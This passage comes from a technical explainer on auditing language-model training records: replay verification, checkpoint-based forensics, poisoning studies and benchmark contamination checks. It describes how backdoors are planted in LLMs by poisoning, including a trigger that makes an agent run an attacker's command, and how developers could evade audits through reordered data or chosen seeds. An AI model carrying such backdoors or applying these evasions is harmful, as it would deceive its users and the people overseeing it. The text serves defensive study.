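Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, M for a segment's text was highest at the checkpoint saved right after that segment. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a different random order. They also found the pattern in Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger ones. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

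A checker can use the pattern to test the logged order. If the order is wrong, a document listed for a segment has a 50% chance of showing a larger rise in M than the median training document. Suppose the checker samples 100 documents from the segment and 65 of them are above the median. If the order were wrong, 65 or more would be above the median only about 0.2% of the time, so the logged order is probably right.

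A related test estimates how many of the listed documents the developer skipped. Suppose the rise in M is below some threshold for 10% of held-out documents but only 1% of documents the model trained on. If the developer skipped half of the listed documents, that half behaves like held-out text, and 5.5% of the list falls below the threshold. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 0.55, an upper estimate of the share skipped. In simulations that skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, the test consistently distinguished altered segments from honest ones using only 1% of the documents. A high estimate doesn't prove that anything is missing, so Choi and colleagues use it to choose segments for retraining.

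Testing the model on older text can also help expose a transcript that joins two separate runs. The model should still predict documents from earlier segments slightly better than held-out text. If that advantage disappears at one checkpoint, the weights probably came from a different run.

These tests take little computation because the checker only has to calculate losses. For each segment, the checker calculates four sets of losses on 1% of the documents. Calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the computation used for training. Retraining the suspicious segments takes additional computation.

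### Why statistical tests miss small additions

The memorisation tests can't detect an undeclared document, because the checker can't calculate its loss without the text. The listed documents still show the usual rise, because the model trained on all of them.

The checker could notice the addition from its effect on the weights. Choi and colleagues added text to one segment of the GPT-2 run, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% more of computer code. Both additions produced a visible jump in the distance between checkpoints, and retraining the segment confirmed that the published weights didn't match the declared data. But their segments were 492 million tokens long, so the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens. An attacker's 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would total about a hundredth of that, and their effect on the distance could easily be too small to distinguish from the normal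 variation between segments.

Retraining is more sensitive, but the checker has to pick the altered segment. If nothing looks suspicious and the checker retrains two of the 18 segments at random, the chance of picking the altered one is 11%. Even then, the checker will detect the change only if it exceeds the tolerance for rounding. Choi and colleagues accept that their method can't yet detect small additions of the kind used to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. They also say they haven't proved the protocol secure, and that it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance.

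One response is to check individual steps instead of long segments. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) recomputes only the model's last layers, which takes about a third as long as a training step, but the smallest attack it tested poisoned 10% of a batch.

### OPEN-1B's exact replay

Gensyn avoided the need for a tolerance by making the arithmetic identical on every supported machine. Its library, RepOps, always adds numbers in the same order, rounds after each multiplication, and replaces extremely small numbers with zero. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how a processor divides up the work.

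The order of additions also has to match across the whole cluster. OPEN-1B trained on six machines with eight graphics processors each. Within each machine, the program adds the gradients in order of processor number. It then combines the machines' totals in pairs, as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6). An auditor with one computer does the work of all 48 processors in turn and adds the results in the same pattern. Donaghy and colleagues say that this works on NVIDIA graphics processors, Apple's chips and ordinary x86 and ARM processors.

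At every step of the original run, the program also hashed each processor's share of the data, weights, gradients and optimiser state. The auditor repeats the step and checks that the hashes match exactly. A single undeclared document would change the gradient and therefore the hashes. The program stores the weights to only about three significant digits, so the change may be too small to alter them. The hashes should still differ, because they also cover the optimiser's running averages, which the program stores more precisely.

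An individual could feasibly replay a single step, but not the whole run. On a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, the reproducible code handled 42,100 tokens per second, or about 5,300 per processor. At that speed, one H100 would need 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for all 400 billion tokens, and ordinary home computers would be slower. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so unless Gensyn supplies the state in between, checking a randomly chosen step means replaying about 50 steps on average, which would take nearly 13 hours on one H100.

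Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers check different steps. The whole run is verified if somebody has checked every step and each step starts from exactly the state the previous one produced. The volunteers would need to coordinate. Checking all 80,957 steps takes one replay each if somebody assigns the steps, but around 960,000 replays in total if everyone picks at random, because later volunteers keep choosing steps others have already checked.

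This slows the developer's training. The table shows how many tokens per second each version of the code processed, using the same model design and batch size.

| Version | One machine | Six machines | Slowdown on six machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard code, 16-bit numbers | 288,000 | 1,136,000 | – |
| Reproducible code, 16-bit numbers | 23,600 | 129,100 | 8.8 times |
| Reproducible code, 8-bit numbers (used for OPEN-1B) | 42,100 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
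| The same with hashing at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 | 6.7 times |

The headline slowdown of about five times excludes hashing, which added around six seconds to every step. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that time by hashing on the graphics processors instead of copying the data to the main processor first. The slowdown is also smaller because most of the calculations were switched to 8-bit numbers, which are faster to compute with but less precise. When both versions used 16-bit numbers, the reproducible code was 12.2 times slower on one machine. The gap is smaller on six machines partly because the cluster's slow network delayed the standard code more.

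The less precise numbers also raised the model's loss, which by the end of training was about 0.2 higher than that of a comparison model trained on the same batches with standard 16-bit code.

The 15-trillion-token run considered earlier would take about 2.1 million processor-hours, and a 5.2-fold slowdown would add nearly 9 million more. Keeping the log adds almost no processor time by comparison, so a developer could reasonably agree to keep detailed records but refuse to train in a way that lets any outsider check them exactly.

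OPEN-1B's auditors also depend on Gensyn's RepOps library, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. A fault in the library would give the same wrong result in the original run and the replay. An independent program that followed the same arithmetic rules would make the audit more convincing.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the computation needed by replaying a random sample of steps on the developer's own hardware during training. The original step and the replay use the same compiled program, so the arithmetic doesn't have to match on other types of machine. A program that runs beside the training code keeps the record, and an outside checker examines it without repeating any training.

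At each step, the program records hashes of the batch and of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. It then uses a random number calculated from those hashes to decide whether to replay the step, so the developer can't behave honestly only on the steps that the program will check. To replay a step, the program restores the earlier state, repeats the update with the declared code and compares the results. Each record also contains a hash of the previous record, which forms a chain like the one described above.

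The program also measures the size of the training code, because a developer could otherwise hide training text in the code without declaring it as data.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program hashes a much smaller summary of them. For example, if a row of three weights is (3, 0, 3) and their fixed multipliers are (⅓, ⅔, ⅔), multiplying each weight by its multiplier and adding the results gives 3. Changing any one weight changes this total, so a cheat has to change at least two weights whose effects cancel out. With l sets of multipliers, a cheat has to change at least l + 1 weights in the row to keep all the totals the same, which makes a spot check of individual weights more likely to find a change. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model with 100 million weights while keeping its summary the same, but the summary revealed every altered version they reported.

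The program stores a secure hash of the data batch and a separate fingerprint of every short run of tokens. Suppose each run has three tokens, and the program computes the fingerprint by multiplying them by 100, 10 and 1, adding the results and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. The tokens 4, 1, 7, 2 contain two runs, 417 and 172, with the fingerprints 29 and 75. To find out whether the model trained on the passage 1, 7, 2, a checker looks for 75 in the record. The passage can be anywhere in a packed sequence, which avoids the problem of documents split between sequences. If none of a passage's fingerprints appear, the checker has evidence that the declared data didn't contain it, although this doesn't rule out a reworded version.

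The drawback is that the record needs nearly one fingerprint per token. At eight bytes each, the fingerprints for 15 trillion tokens would take 120 TB, twice as much space as the text. However, the checker can process the record as it arrives without storing all of it.

Liu and Sharma measured the slowdown on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With 1% of steps replayed, training a model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They ran this test on two GPUs and averaged the results over 100 million tokens of training, so it is unclear whether the slowdown would stay as low on thousands of GPUs.

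### The odds of catching an altered step

If the program replays a share p of the steps at random and the developer altered k of them, the chance of replaying at least one altered step is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Altered steps | Replaying 1% | Replaying 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Replaying 1% of the steps works well against a change that affects hundreds of them, because the chance of detection depends on the number of altered steps rather than the number of altered documents. If a developer added one document to each of 250 steps, the program would probably replay at least one of those steps. If all 250 documents were in one batch, the chance of replaying that step would be 1%. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered step, the program would have to replay 95% of the run.

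The table assumes that the program detects every altered step it replays. This is fair for an undeclared document, because training on it changes the optimiser's running averages, which the replay compares in full. Liu and Sharma's proven guarantee is much weaker if someone changes the weights directly and leaves the running averages as declared. If they change only 21 of a model's 2 billion weights, in a way that leaves the summary the same, the guaranteed chance of detection is 1% × 21 / 2 billion, or about one in ten billion, because the proof relies only on comparing one randomly chosen weight. Such a small change may have little effect on the model, but the proof doesn't rule out a harmful one.

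A developer could also restart the run until the program happened to pick no altered steps. With 250 altered steps, this would take about 12 attempts on average. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma require the checker to register every attempt and reject any that the developer abandons. Large runs often crash or go back to an earlier checkpoint for legitimate reasons, so a practical version would need to let the developer resume without deleting the abandoned steps from the record.

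The system's main weakness is that the program that keeps the record runs on a computer the developer controls. If the developer could change or imitate the program, the record would be worthless. Liu and Sharma protect it by scrambling its code so that it is hard to read or alter, and by having it check the other software on the machine. They say that the program's security is an engineering assumption, and describe part of the protection as "best-effort". With OPEN-1B, an outsider can instead repeat a step on a separate computer, but training is much slower.

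### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the developer's machine. It proves mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the private inputs. A developer could prove that certain weights came from running the declared code on the documents behind a published Merkle root. Training on any undeclared document would make that statement false, so the checker wouldn't need to sample the data or see it.

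Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself, because the developer has to express every operation in a form that the proof covers. Liu and Sharma cite a system called zkDL, which takes just under a second per training step for a network with 10 million weights. OPEN-1B has 161 times as many weights, so if the time grew in proportion, a proof would take up to 161 seconds per step, compared with 28 seconds for the step itself at OPEN-1B's already slow pace. The real figure could be much higher, since this estimate ignores batch size.

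Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that zero-knowledge verification could work for the largest models. Liu and Sharma classify the paper as a formal sketch that uses dedicated hardware. By that description, the paper proposes a design but does not demonstrate it. Replay remains the more practical option until somebody measures how much computation it takes to prove a large training run.

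The same technique would take less computation if it were used to prove only that the record-keeping program in Training Witnesses ran correctly. Liu and Sharma assume a proof of this kind in their formal argument, but they used scrambled code in their experiments because it is faster.

### Detecting descent from another model

A log can be accurate for every step and still be misleading if the starting weights came from another model. The developer may have copied someone else's work, or trained the model on undeclared data before the official first step. Choi and colleagues' protocol prevents this by calculating the starting weights from the seed. Without such a rule, a checker who suspects a particular source can use Kuditipudi and colleagues' order-based test, described above for matching a Pythia model to its dataset.

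The checker needs the original model's ordering log and the probability that the suspect model assigns to each training sequence. Suppose five sequences entered the original run in the order 1 to 5, and the suspect model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 from least to most probable. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a sequence's two ranks and n is the number of sequences. Here the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders of five sequences, eight give a correlation at least that high, so this would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

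Real correlations are much weaker, but the checker can use far more sequences. With 100,000 sequences, a correlation of 0.02 would occur by chance about once in eight billion tests. Some text is easier to predict than other text, which adds noise. The checker can reduce this noise by subtracting the log-probabilities given by an unrelated model.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong correlation by chance was about one in 100 million or less, so the trace of the original order usually survives fine-tuning. The original developer doesn't have to plant anything in the model beforehand. Unrelated models trained on the same documents don't cause extra false alarms, because the test depends only on the order.

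They also developed two versions for a checker who has only text that the suspect model may have written. The first tests whether more of the phrases that the text shares with the training data come from late in the run, which takes several hundred thousand tokens of text. The second repeats the last part of the original training, for example the final 1%, with the data in different orders. If the text is unusually probable under the original model compared with the retrained ones, it probably came from the original or a model derived from it. This version needs only a few hundred tokens of text, but the retraining costs money.

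A strong correlation shows that the suspect model's training depended on the original run. It can't show that a log is complete, because a model can reflect one data order even if it also trained on any amount of undeclared text.

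## Tracing poisoned or faulty documents after training

Suppose a developer learns that its language model tells beekeepers that a harmful pesticide is safe for bees. The developer wants to know which training documents taught the model this, and whether someone planted them. With a reliable ordering log and a series of saved checkpoints, an investigator can work backwards from the false answer:

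1. Reproduce the symptom with a fixed set of prompts and count how often it occurs.
2. Give the same prompts to the saved checkpoints to find the interval in which the symptom appeared.
3. Use the log to list the documents that the model read in that interval.
4. Rank the documents by how likely they are to have caused the symptom.
5. Confirm the result, ideally by repeating the interval without the suspected documents.

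Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Between checkpoints, the model trains on 1,024,000 sequences, or about 2.1 billion tokens, which is 1/143 of the run. Suppose the investigator asks each checkpoint 200 questions about the pesticide and gets the false answer 4 times at step 61,000 and 80 times at step 62,000. Step k starts at entry 1024k of the published data, so the suspect sequences are entries 62,464,000 to 63,487,999. At 1,000 tokens per document, they contain about 2.1 million documents. A search for the pesticide's name might narrow these to a few hundred.

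If the symptom persists once it appears, the investigator can find the interval in which it first appeared by testing eight checkpoints, halving the range with each test. Testing every checkpoint is safer, because a symptom can fade and return.

Wider spacing between checkpoints makes the list of documents to search longer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually keeping only one per 5,000 steps permanently. The largest model, with 375 billion weights, read 33.6 million tokens per step, so its permanent checkpoints are about 168 billion tokens apart, 80 times the spacing of Pythia's. Keeping every checkpoint would have narrowed the search to about 8.4 billion tokens.

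### Loss spikes and other training faults

Faults that disturb training are the easiest to trace, because the program measures the loss at every step. A loss spike, which is a sudden jump in the loss, narrows the search to one or a few batches.

Google's PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, PaLM's trainers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. This allowed training to continue but didn't show what was wrong with the data. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) still described the causes of loss spikes as a matter of intense discussion.

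For OLMo 2, Ai2 examined the text in the batches where spikes occurred. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that these batches often contained long stretches of the same short string of tokens repeated. The team removed every document with 32 or more such repeats and made the training program ignore any that remained. In a comparison of two runs, ignoring these sequences eliminated many of the gradient spikes, but not all.

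Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum2 Technical Report*, found something similar in a coding model from the software company JetBrains. They traced two spikes at the very start of training to sequences with hardly any variety, such as a single token repeated 8,192 times, and then filtered out every sequence with fewer than 82 different tokens.

A repetitive sequence doesn't always cause a spike, however. Ai2 found the same strings in batches without spikes. A string could cause a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one, or in one data order but not another. Comparing the two runs therefore gives better evidence than reading the text of any single batch.

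Two of the models in *K2-Horizon*, with 7 and 32 billion weights, received the same batches at every step. The smaller model had 509 spikes and the larger one 105, including those in attempts that the team later abandoned. The documents can't explain this gap because both models received the same ones, and model size may not explain it either because the learning rates also differed. In a pair of runs like this, a spike at the same step in both models would suggest a bad batch, while a spike in only one would suggest a problem with that model's weights or settings.

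A loss spike that recurs across retries may not come from a bad batch. Near step 199,555 of the 375-billion-weight run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted repeatedly from step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there. When the team restarted from step 196,000 instead, the model passed the same point without trouble. The account mentions no change to the data, so the cause was probably the saved weights and optimiser state, or their combination with the batch. An investigator who examined only the batch at step 199,538 could have blamed harmless documents.

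Repairing a training spike can also change the data order. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, describes a program that skips the update when it detects a spike and puts the data back into later batches at random. Anyone who recalculated the order from the original seed and manifest would place those documents at the skipped step and miss the later step when they changed the weights. If the documents were faulty, the program would also have spread them over many batches.

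Harmless text can cause a fault because of how software arranges it. In Kojic and colleagues' run, the loss dipped briefly 16 times in each of three training phases. Their software had sorted the sequences by a hash of their tokens. Some long documents were so repetitive that splitting them produced identical sequences, which the sorting then placed side by side. Each phase used 16 data files, and the duplicates fell at about the same place in every file, so the loss dipped once per file. A manifest with one hash per document wouldn't reveal the duplicates, because they came from within single documents, but a log with one hash per sequence would show the same value several times in a row. Kojic and colleagues found no measurable effect on training and left the duplicates in.

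### How many poisoned documents it takes

Poisoned documents may not affect the loss, so the investigator usually has to start from the model's behaviour. There may also be very few of them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to find out how the number of poisoned documents an attack needs changes with model size (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

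The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, the team also trained models on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and trained every combination with three seeds.

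Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. This was meant to create a backdoor, so that the model would write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably degraded.

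The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but it failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor began to work at a similar point in training for each size, after the model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

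The number 250 applies to a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, which is simple to teach. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data of an existing assistant model so that it would answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

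The team also tested whether it matters how the poison is spread across batches. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint halfway through its run and tried to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned text made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and these batches came every one, two or five steps. The attack's success depended mainly on the total number of poisoned examples the model had trained on.

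When poisoned examples made up a larger share of each poisoned batch, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest this may be because the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. If so, an attacker may do better to spread the poison across many batches than to pack it into a few.

The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text only. The speed varied with the method of inserting the poison, but three cases were too few to show why. Because a backdoor can fade, there is reason to test every checkpoint rather than use a binary search.

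### Why evenly spread poison defeats the search

If someone spreads 250 poisoned documents evenly over a Pythia run, each interval of 1,000 steps contains fewer than two on average, and about 25 of the 143 intervals contain none. Suppose the false answer about the pesticide becomes noticeable once the model has read 150 of the poisoned documents, at around step 86,000. The investigator sees the false answer appear between steps 85,000 and 86,000 and lists the 2.1 million documents from that interval, but only one or two of them are poisoned. The other 148 or so that the model has read came earlier, and another 100 are still to come.

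Even if the investigator finds the right two documents, the attempt to confirm them will probably fail. When the investigator repeats the interval without them, the model has still read 148 other poisoned documents, so the symptom will be almost as strong as before, and the investigator would wrongly rule out both documents. Finding the whole set requires searching all 143 intervals, so the checkpoints save no work.

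A good shuffle scatters documents over the entire run, even if they all appeared on one website on the same day, so an attacker doesn't have to arrange this. It also makes the number of documents read from each website rise at a nearly constant rate, so comparing those counts with the growth of the symptom doesn't help find the source.

Searching by interval works better when a source enters training at a known time. In the Mellum 2 run, the share of code rose from 23% to 42% and then to 59%, and the team introduced new collections at both changes. If a symptom appeared soon after one of these changes, the new collections would be the obvious place to look. The same applies to fine-tuning, which uses a separate and much smaller dataset.

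But a symptom that appears in one stage of training can have its cause in another. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion weights on web text in which up to 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when its instructions contained a certain kind of file path.

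The attack rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the models hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive instructions. It emerged during clean fine-tuning. The largest model then issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92% of the test prompts. Two more stages of clean training left this rate almost unchanged.

An investigator who tested only the saved checkpoints would date the backdoor to the fine-tuning stage and search a dataset that contained no poison. The investigator could instead give every pretraining checkpoint the same fine-tuning before testing it, but a run with Pythia's checkpoint spacing would need 143 rounds of fine-tuning. Standard ability benchmarks would not reveal the backdoor either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

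Without the trigger, the investigator can't reproduce the symptom on any checkpoint. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers without the training data. Three methods that used the model's gradients to improve a prompt step by step never found a planted trigger. Instead, they found strings that bypassed the model's safeguards in general.

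A simpler method was to try about 24,000 tokens one at a time and record how often each produced the harmful behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, an advantage a real investigator wouldn't have. Trying every multi-token phrase would take far too long, but an investigator with the training documents could try only unusual phrases that occur in a few hundred of them.

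### What forensic methods need the developer to keep

Methods for tracing poisoned documents usually start from one bad output and search the whole dataset, so they don't depend on when the behaviour appeared. They differ in what the developer must have stored.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) studies image and malware classifiers. In its scenario, an attacker poisons part of the training data and later submits an input that the model misclassifies. The investigator has that exact input, the wrong answer, the model, the training program and all the training data.

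Testing the examples one at a time works badly because poisoning is a group effect, and removing one or two examples may change almost nothing, as with the pesticide documents. Shan and colleagues therefore sort the examples into clusters according to their effect on the model's weights. They then use a fast method to remove a cluster's influence from the model and judge whether the wrong answer depends on that cluster. The program discards the clusters that appear unrelated to the wrong answer, divides the rest again and repeats this until only the suspected poison is left.

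Across six kinds of attack, the program's precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) was more than 98.4%, and its recall (the share of poisoned examples that it flagged) was at least 96.8%. An older method, which estimated the influence of each example separately, had a precision and recall below 69% on a small image dataset. On a larger one, it hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. But Shan and colleagues didn't test language models, and clustering trillions of tokens by their effect on billions of weights would be a much bigger task.

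Other work traces people rather than documents. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the resulting weight changes. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the participants responsible for a misclassified input. Such methods typically assume that somebody saved the gradients during training, which would take a lot of storage for an ordinary language model. One gradient for OPEN-1B at four bytes per weight is 6.4 GB, so keeping one for each of its 80,957 steps would take about 520 TB, compared with 1.6 TB for the tokens.

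*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method that needs no gradients. It applies to code-completion models that have learned to suggest insecure code from poisoned fine-tuning files. The developer starts with a prompt and harmful completion reported by a user, and still has all the fine-tuning files.

CodeTracer first has another language model describe the unsafe behaviour in a form that doesn't depend on variable names or layout. A second program then converts code into lists of numbers to compare the harmful completion with every function in every file. Each file gets the score of its most similar function, because a few harmful lines could otherwise go unnoticed in a long file. Finally, the language model reads the highest-scoring files and decides whether each contains the same unsafe behaviour.

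Gao and colleagues tested the method on ten attacks, most of them with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, and report consistently high accuracy. Accuracy alone is a weak measure with so few poisoned files, because a program that labeled every file clean would be right 99.975% of the time. A method that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean files would produce 80 false positives and at most 20 true positives. CodeTracer limits this problem by passing only a fixed number of files to the last stage.

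| Work | What it searches for | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Poisoned training examples | All training data, the model, the training program, the exact input and wrong answer |
| Jia and colleagues | Malicious participants | Gradients saved during training |
| Gao and colleagues | Poisoned code files | The fine-tuning files, the prompt and the harmful completion |

CodeTracer assumes that the original model was clean, so it would search the wrong files in a case like that of Hu and colleagues. It also assumes that the harmful code resembles the files that caused it.

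Poisoned text doesn't have to resemble the behaviour it causes. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without putting either in the training data. They wrote sequences whose gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret text, so training on these sequences changed the weights in nearly the same way as training on the secret text. They needed to poison fewer than 0.005% of the tokens. They developed the technique to let dataset owners detect unauthorised use, but an attacker could use it too. Searching the documents for the secret response would then find nothing, so an investigator would have to rank them by their effect on the weights.

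None of the three forensic methods uses an ordering log, but a log would help show that they are searching the right data. Gao and colleagues, for example, assume that the stored files are the ones the model trained on. If somebody had removed the poisoned files after training, CodeTracer could not find them, but the log would still list their hashes.

### Harm from the order of clean documents

Someone who controls the loading program could change a model without adding, removing or editing any documents. For example, the one-weight model described earlier could be trained on three harmless documents with targets of 8 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C.

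| Order | Weight after each step | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 4, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2, 5, 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A, B, C | 4, 2, 3 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0, 4, 4 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2, 1, 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B, C, A | 0, 2, 5 | 5 |

All six runs have the same manifest and Merkle root, but their final weights range from 2 to 5. A saboteur who wanted the highest weight would choose the order B, C, A. Checking the documents for poison wouldn't reveal the sabotage, because they contain none.

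In a real run each document has a much smaller effect, so a saboteur would have to rearrange many of them. Accidents show that order can disturb training at full scale. Marin's poor shuffle coincided with a shift in the loss, and some of OLMo 2's repetitive strings caused a spike in one order but not in another. Using the order to plant a chosen behaviour in a large language model would be considerably harder, and these accidents don't show that it is possible.

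An auditor can look for a manipulated order by comparing the log with the order recalculated from the seed. A saboteur could get past this check by trying many seeds and keeping the most harmful one. Choi and colleagues' rule, which calculates the seed from the data, makes this harder but still lets the developer choose a 32-bit number, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible seeds. The saboteur would need a way to predict the effect of each order with little compute, because a full training run for each seed would take far too much.

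The auditor can also check whether the order looks random. If mathematics makes up 8% of the sequences, a batch of 1,024 should contain about 82 mathematical sequences, and two thirds of batches should be within 9 of that. A fair shuffle would practically never produce a batch with 200. This check covers only the properties the auditor thinks to test. A saboteur could keep the sources evenly mixed and still put every document that praises the pesticide near the end of the run, which the auditor would have to read the documents to notice.

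### Searching a record that contains only hashes

If the developer publishes hashes without the documents, an investigator can check whether a particular document was in the training data but can't search the data for suspicious ones. Suppose a beekeeping association finds an archived web page that praises the pesticide and believes that the manufacturer planted it. The investigator hashes the page and finds the same value in the manifest. The log shows that the page entered training at steps 20,117, 61,340 and 118,902, and counted fully towards the loss each time. If the developer committed to these records in advance, it can't plausibly deny that they list the page. The records don't establish whether the page caused the false answer.

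An investigator who starts from the false answer can't trace it to the poisoned documents. The log still narrows the search to one interval, but that leaves about 2.1 million hashes. The investigator can't search them for the pesticide's name, compare them with the false answer or cluster them by their effect on the weights. Guessing the text of a poisoned document is also infeasible, since those used by Souly and colleagues each contained at least 400 random tokens.

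Confirming that one document is poisoned doesn't reveal the others either. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poisoned documents on 10,000 topics and in up to 50 styles, from forum answers to manual pages. The documents all supported the same backdoor, but their hashes had nothing in common, and near-duplicate signatures would probably have missed most of the links between them too.

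Metadata can partly make up for the missing text. If the manifest includes web addresses, the investigator can list every document from the manufacturer's website and look up when each one entered training. The investigator could then download the pages, although some may have changed since the developer collected them.

The developer could also search its private copy of the text for the investigator and give an inclusion proof for each document it finds. The investigator would still have to trust the developer's claim that the search found every matching document.

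## Checking whether benchmark questions were in the training data

Searching for benchmark questions is easier than tracing unknown poisoned documents, because the benchmark's owner knows exactly what text to look for. Which record to check depends on what the owner wants to find out.

| What the owner wants to know | What to consult |
|---|---|
| Was this exact test file available to the run? | The hash of each document |
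| Did any document quote this question? | Hashes of overlapping runs of words, or the text itself |
| Did any document reword or translate it? | The text itself |
| How often did the model read it, and how long before the end of training? | The ordering log, once another record has identified the document |

### From whole files to runs of words

Suppose a benchmark is a 500-question beekeeping exam. If someone put the exam file online and a crawler saved it unchanged, its hash is in the manifest and a single lookup finds it. But if a forum user quotes one of the questions in a long post about hives, the post has an unrelated hash, so the lookup misses it. Near-duplicate signatures wouldn't help, because they compare whole documents and the question is a tiny part of the post.

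The usual solution is to hash each shingle separately and compare the hashes. Contamination researchers call shingles n-grams, where n is the number of words in each run. The question has 15 words, so it has eight runs of eight words, starting with "how many days does a worker honey bee". The forum post contains all eight, so their hashes match. The table shows how many of these runs appear in different versions of the question.

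| Version in the training data | 5-word runs | 8-word runs | 13-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 11 of 11 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| The same without "honey" | 6 of 11 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| "What is the development time, in days, of a worker honey bee?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| German translation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting one word hides the question from a search for 13-word runs, and a paraphrase or translation hides it from all three searches. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 words or tokens. For nearly every model and benchmark, the longer runs missed questions that appeared to have raised the model's score. Very short runs, however, match ordinary phrases by accident. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) also points out that an eight-word search is impractical for questions with fewer than eight words.

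*MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an openly available training dataset, still uses 13-word runs. Its program lowercases the benchmark text, removes common words such as "the", and filters out exam instructions and other standard phrases. It then hashes the runs and discards any hash that also occurs in the part of the benchmark meant for training, so that permitted practice material doesn't count as a leak. Removing common words would leave the bee question with eight or nine words, too few for a 13-word run unless the program joined the question to its answer options.

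A developer can do this check without storing a hash for every run in the training data. With eight runs per question, the exam has only 4,000 hashes, which fit easily in memory while a program reads the training text. But each new benchmark requires another pass through the text.

### The matching rule in Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program called decon, which works with tokens instead of words. It looks up n-grams from each training document at regular intervals in an index of benchmark questions. When it finds a match, it extends the match in both directions and stops following a question after 11 n-grams have failed to match, so a small edit doesn't end the search. It then calculates the overlap:

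O = (total weight of the matched n-grams) / (total weight of all the question's n-grams)

Rare n-grams have larger weights. If a question has four n-grams with weights of 1, 1, 3 and 5, and a document contains the last two, the overlap is 8/10, although only half of the n-grams match.

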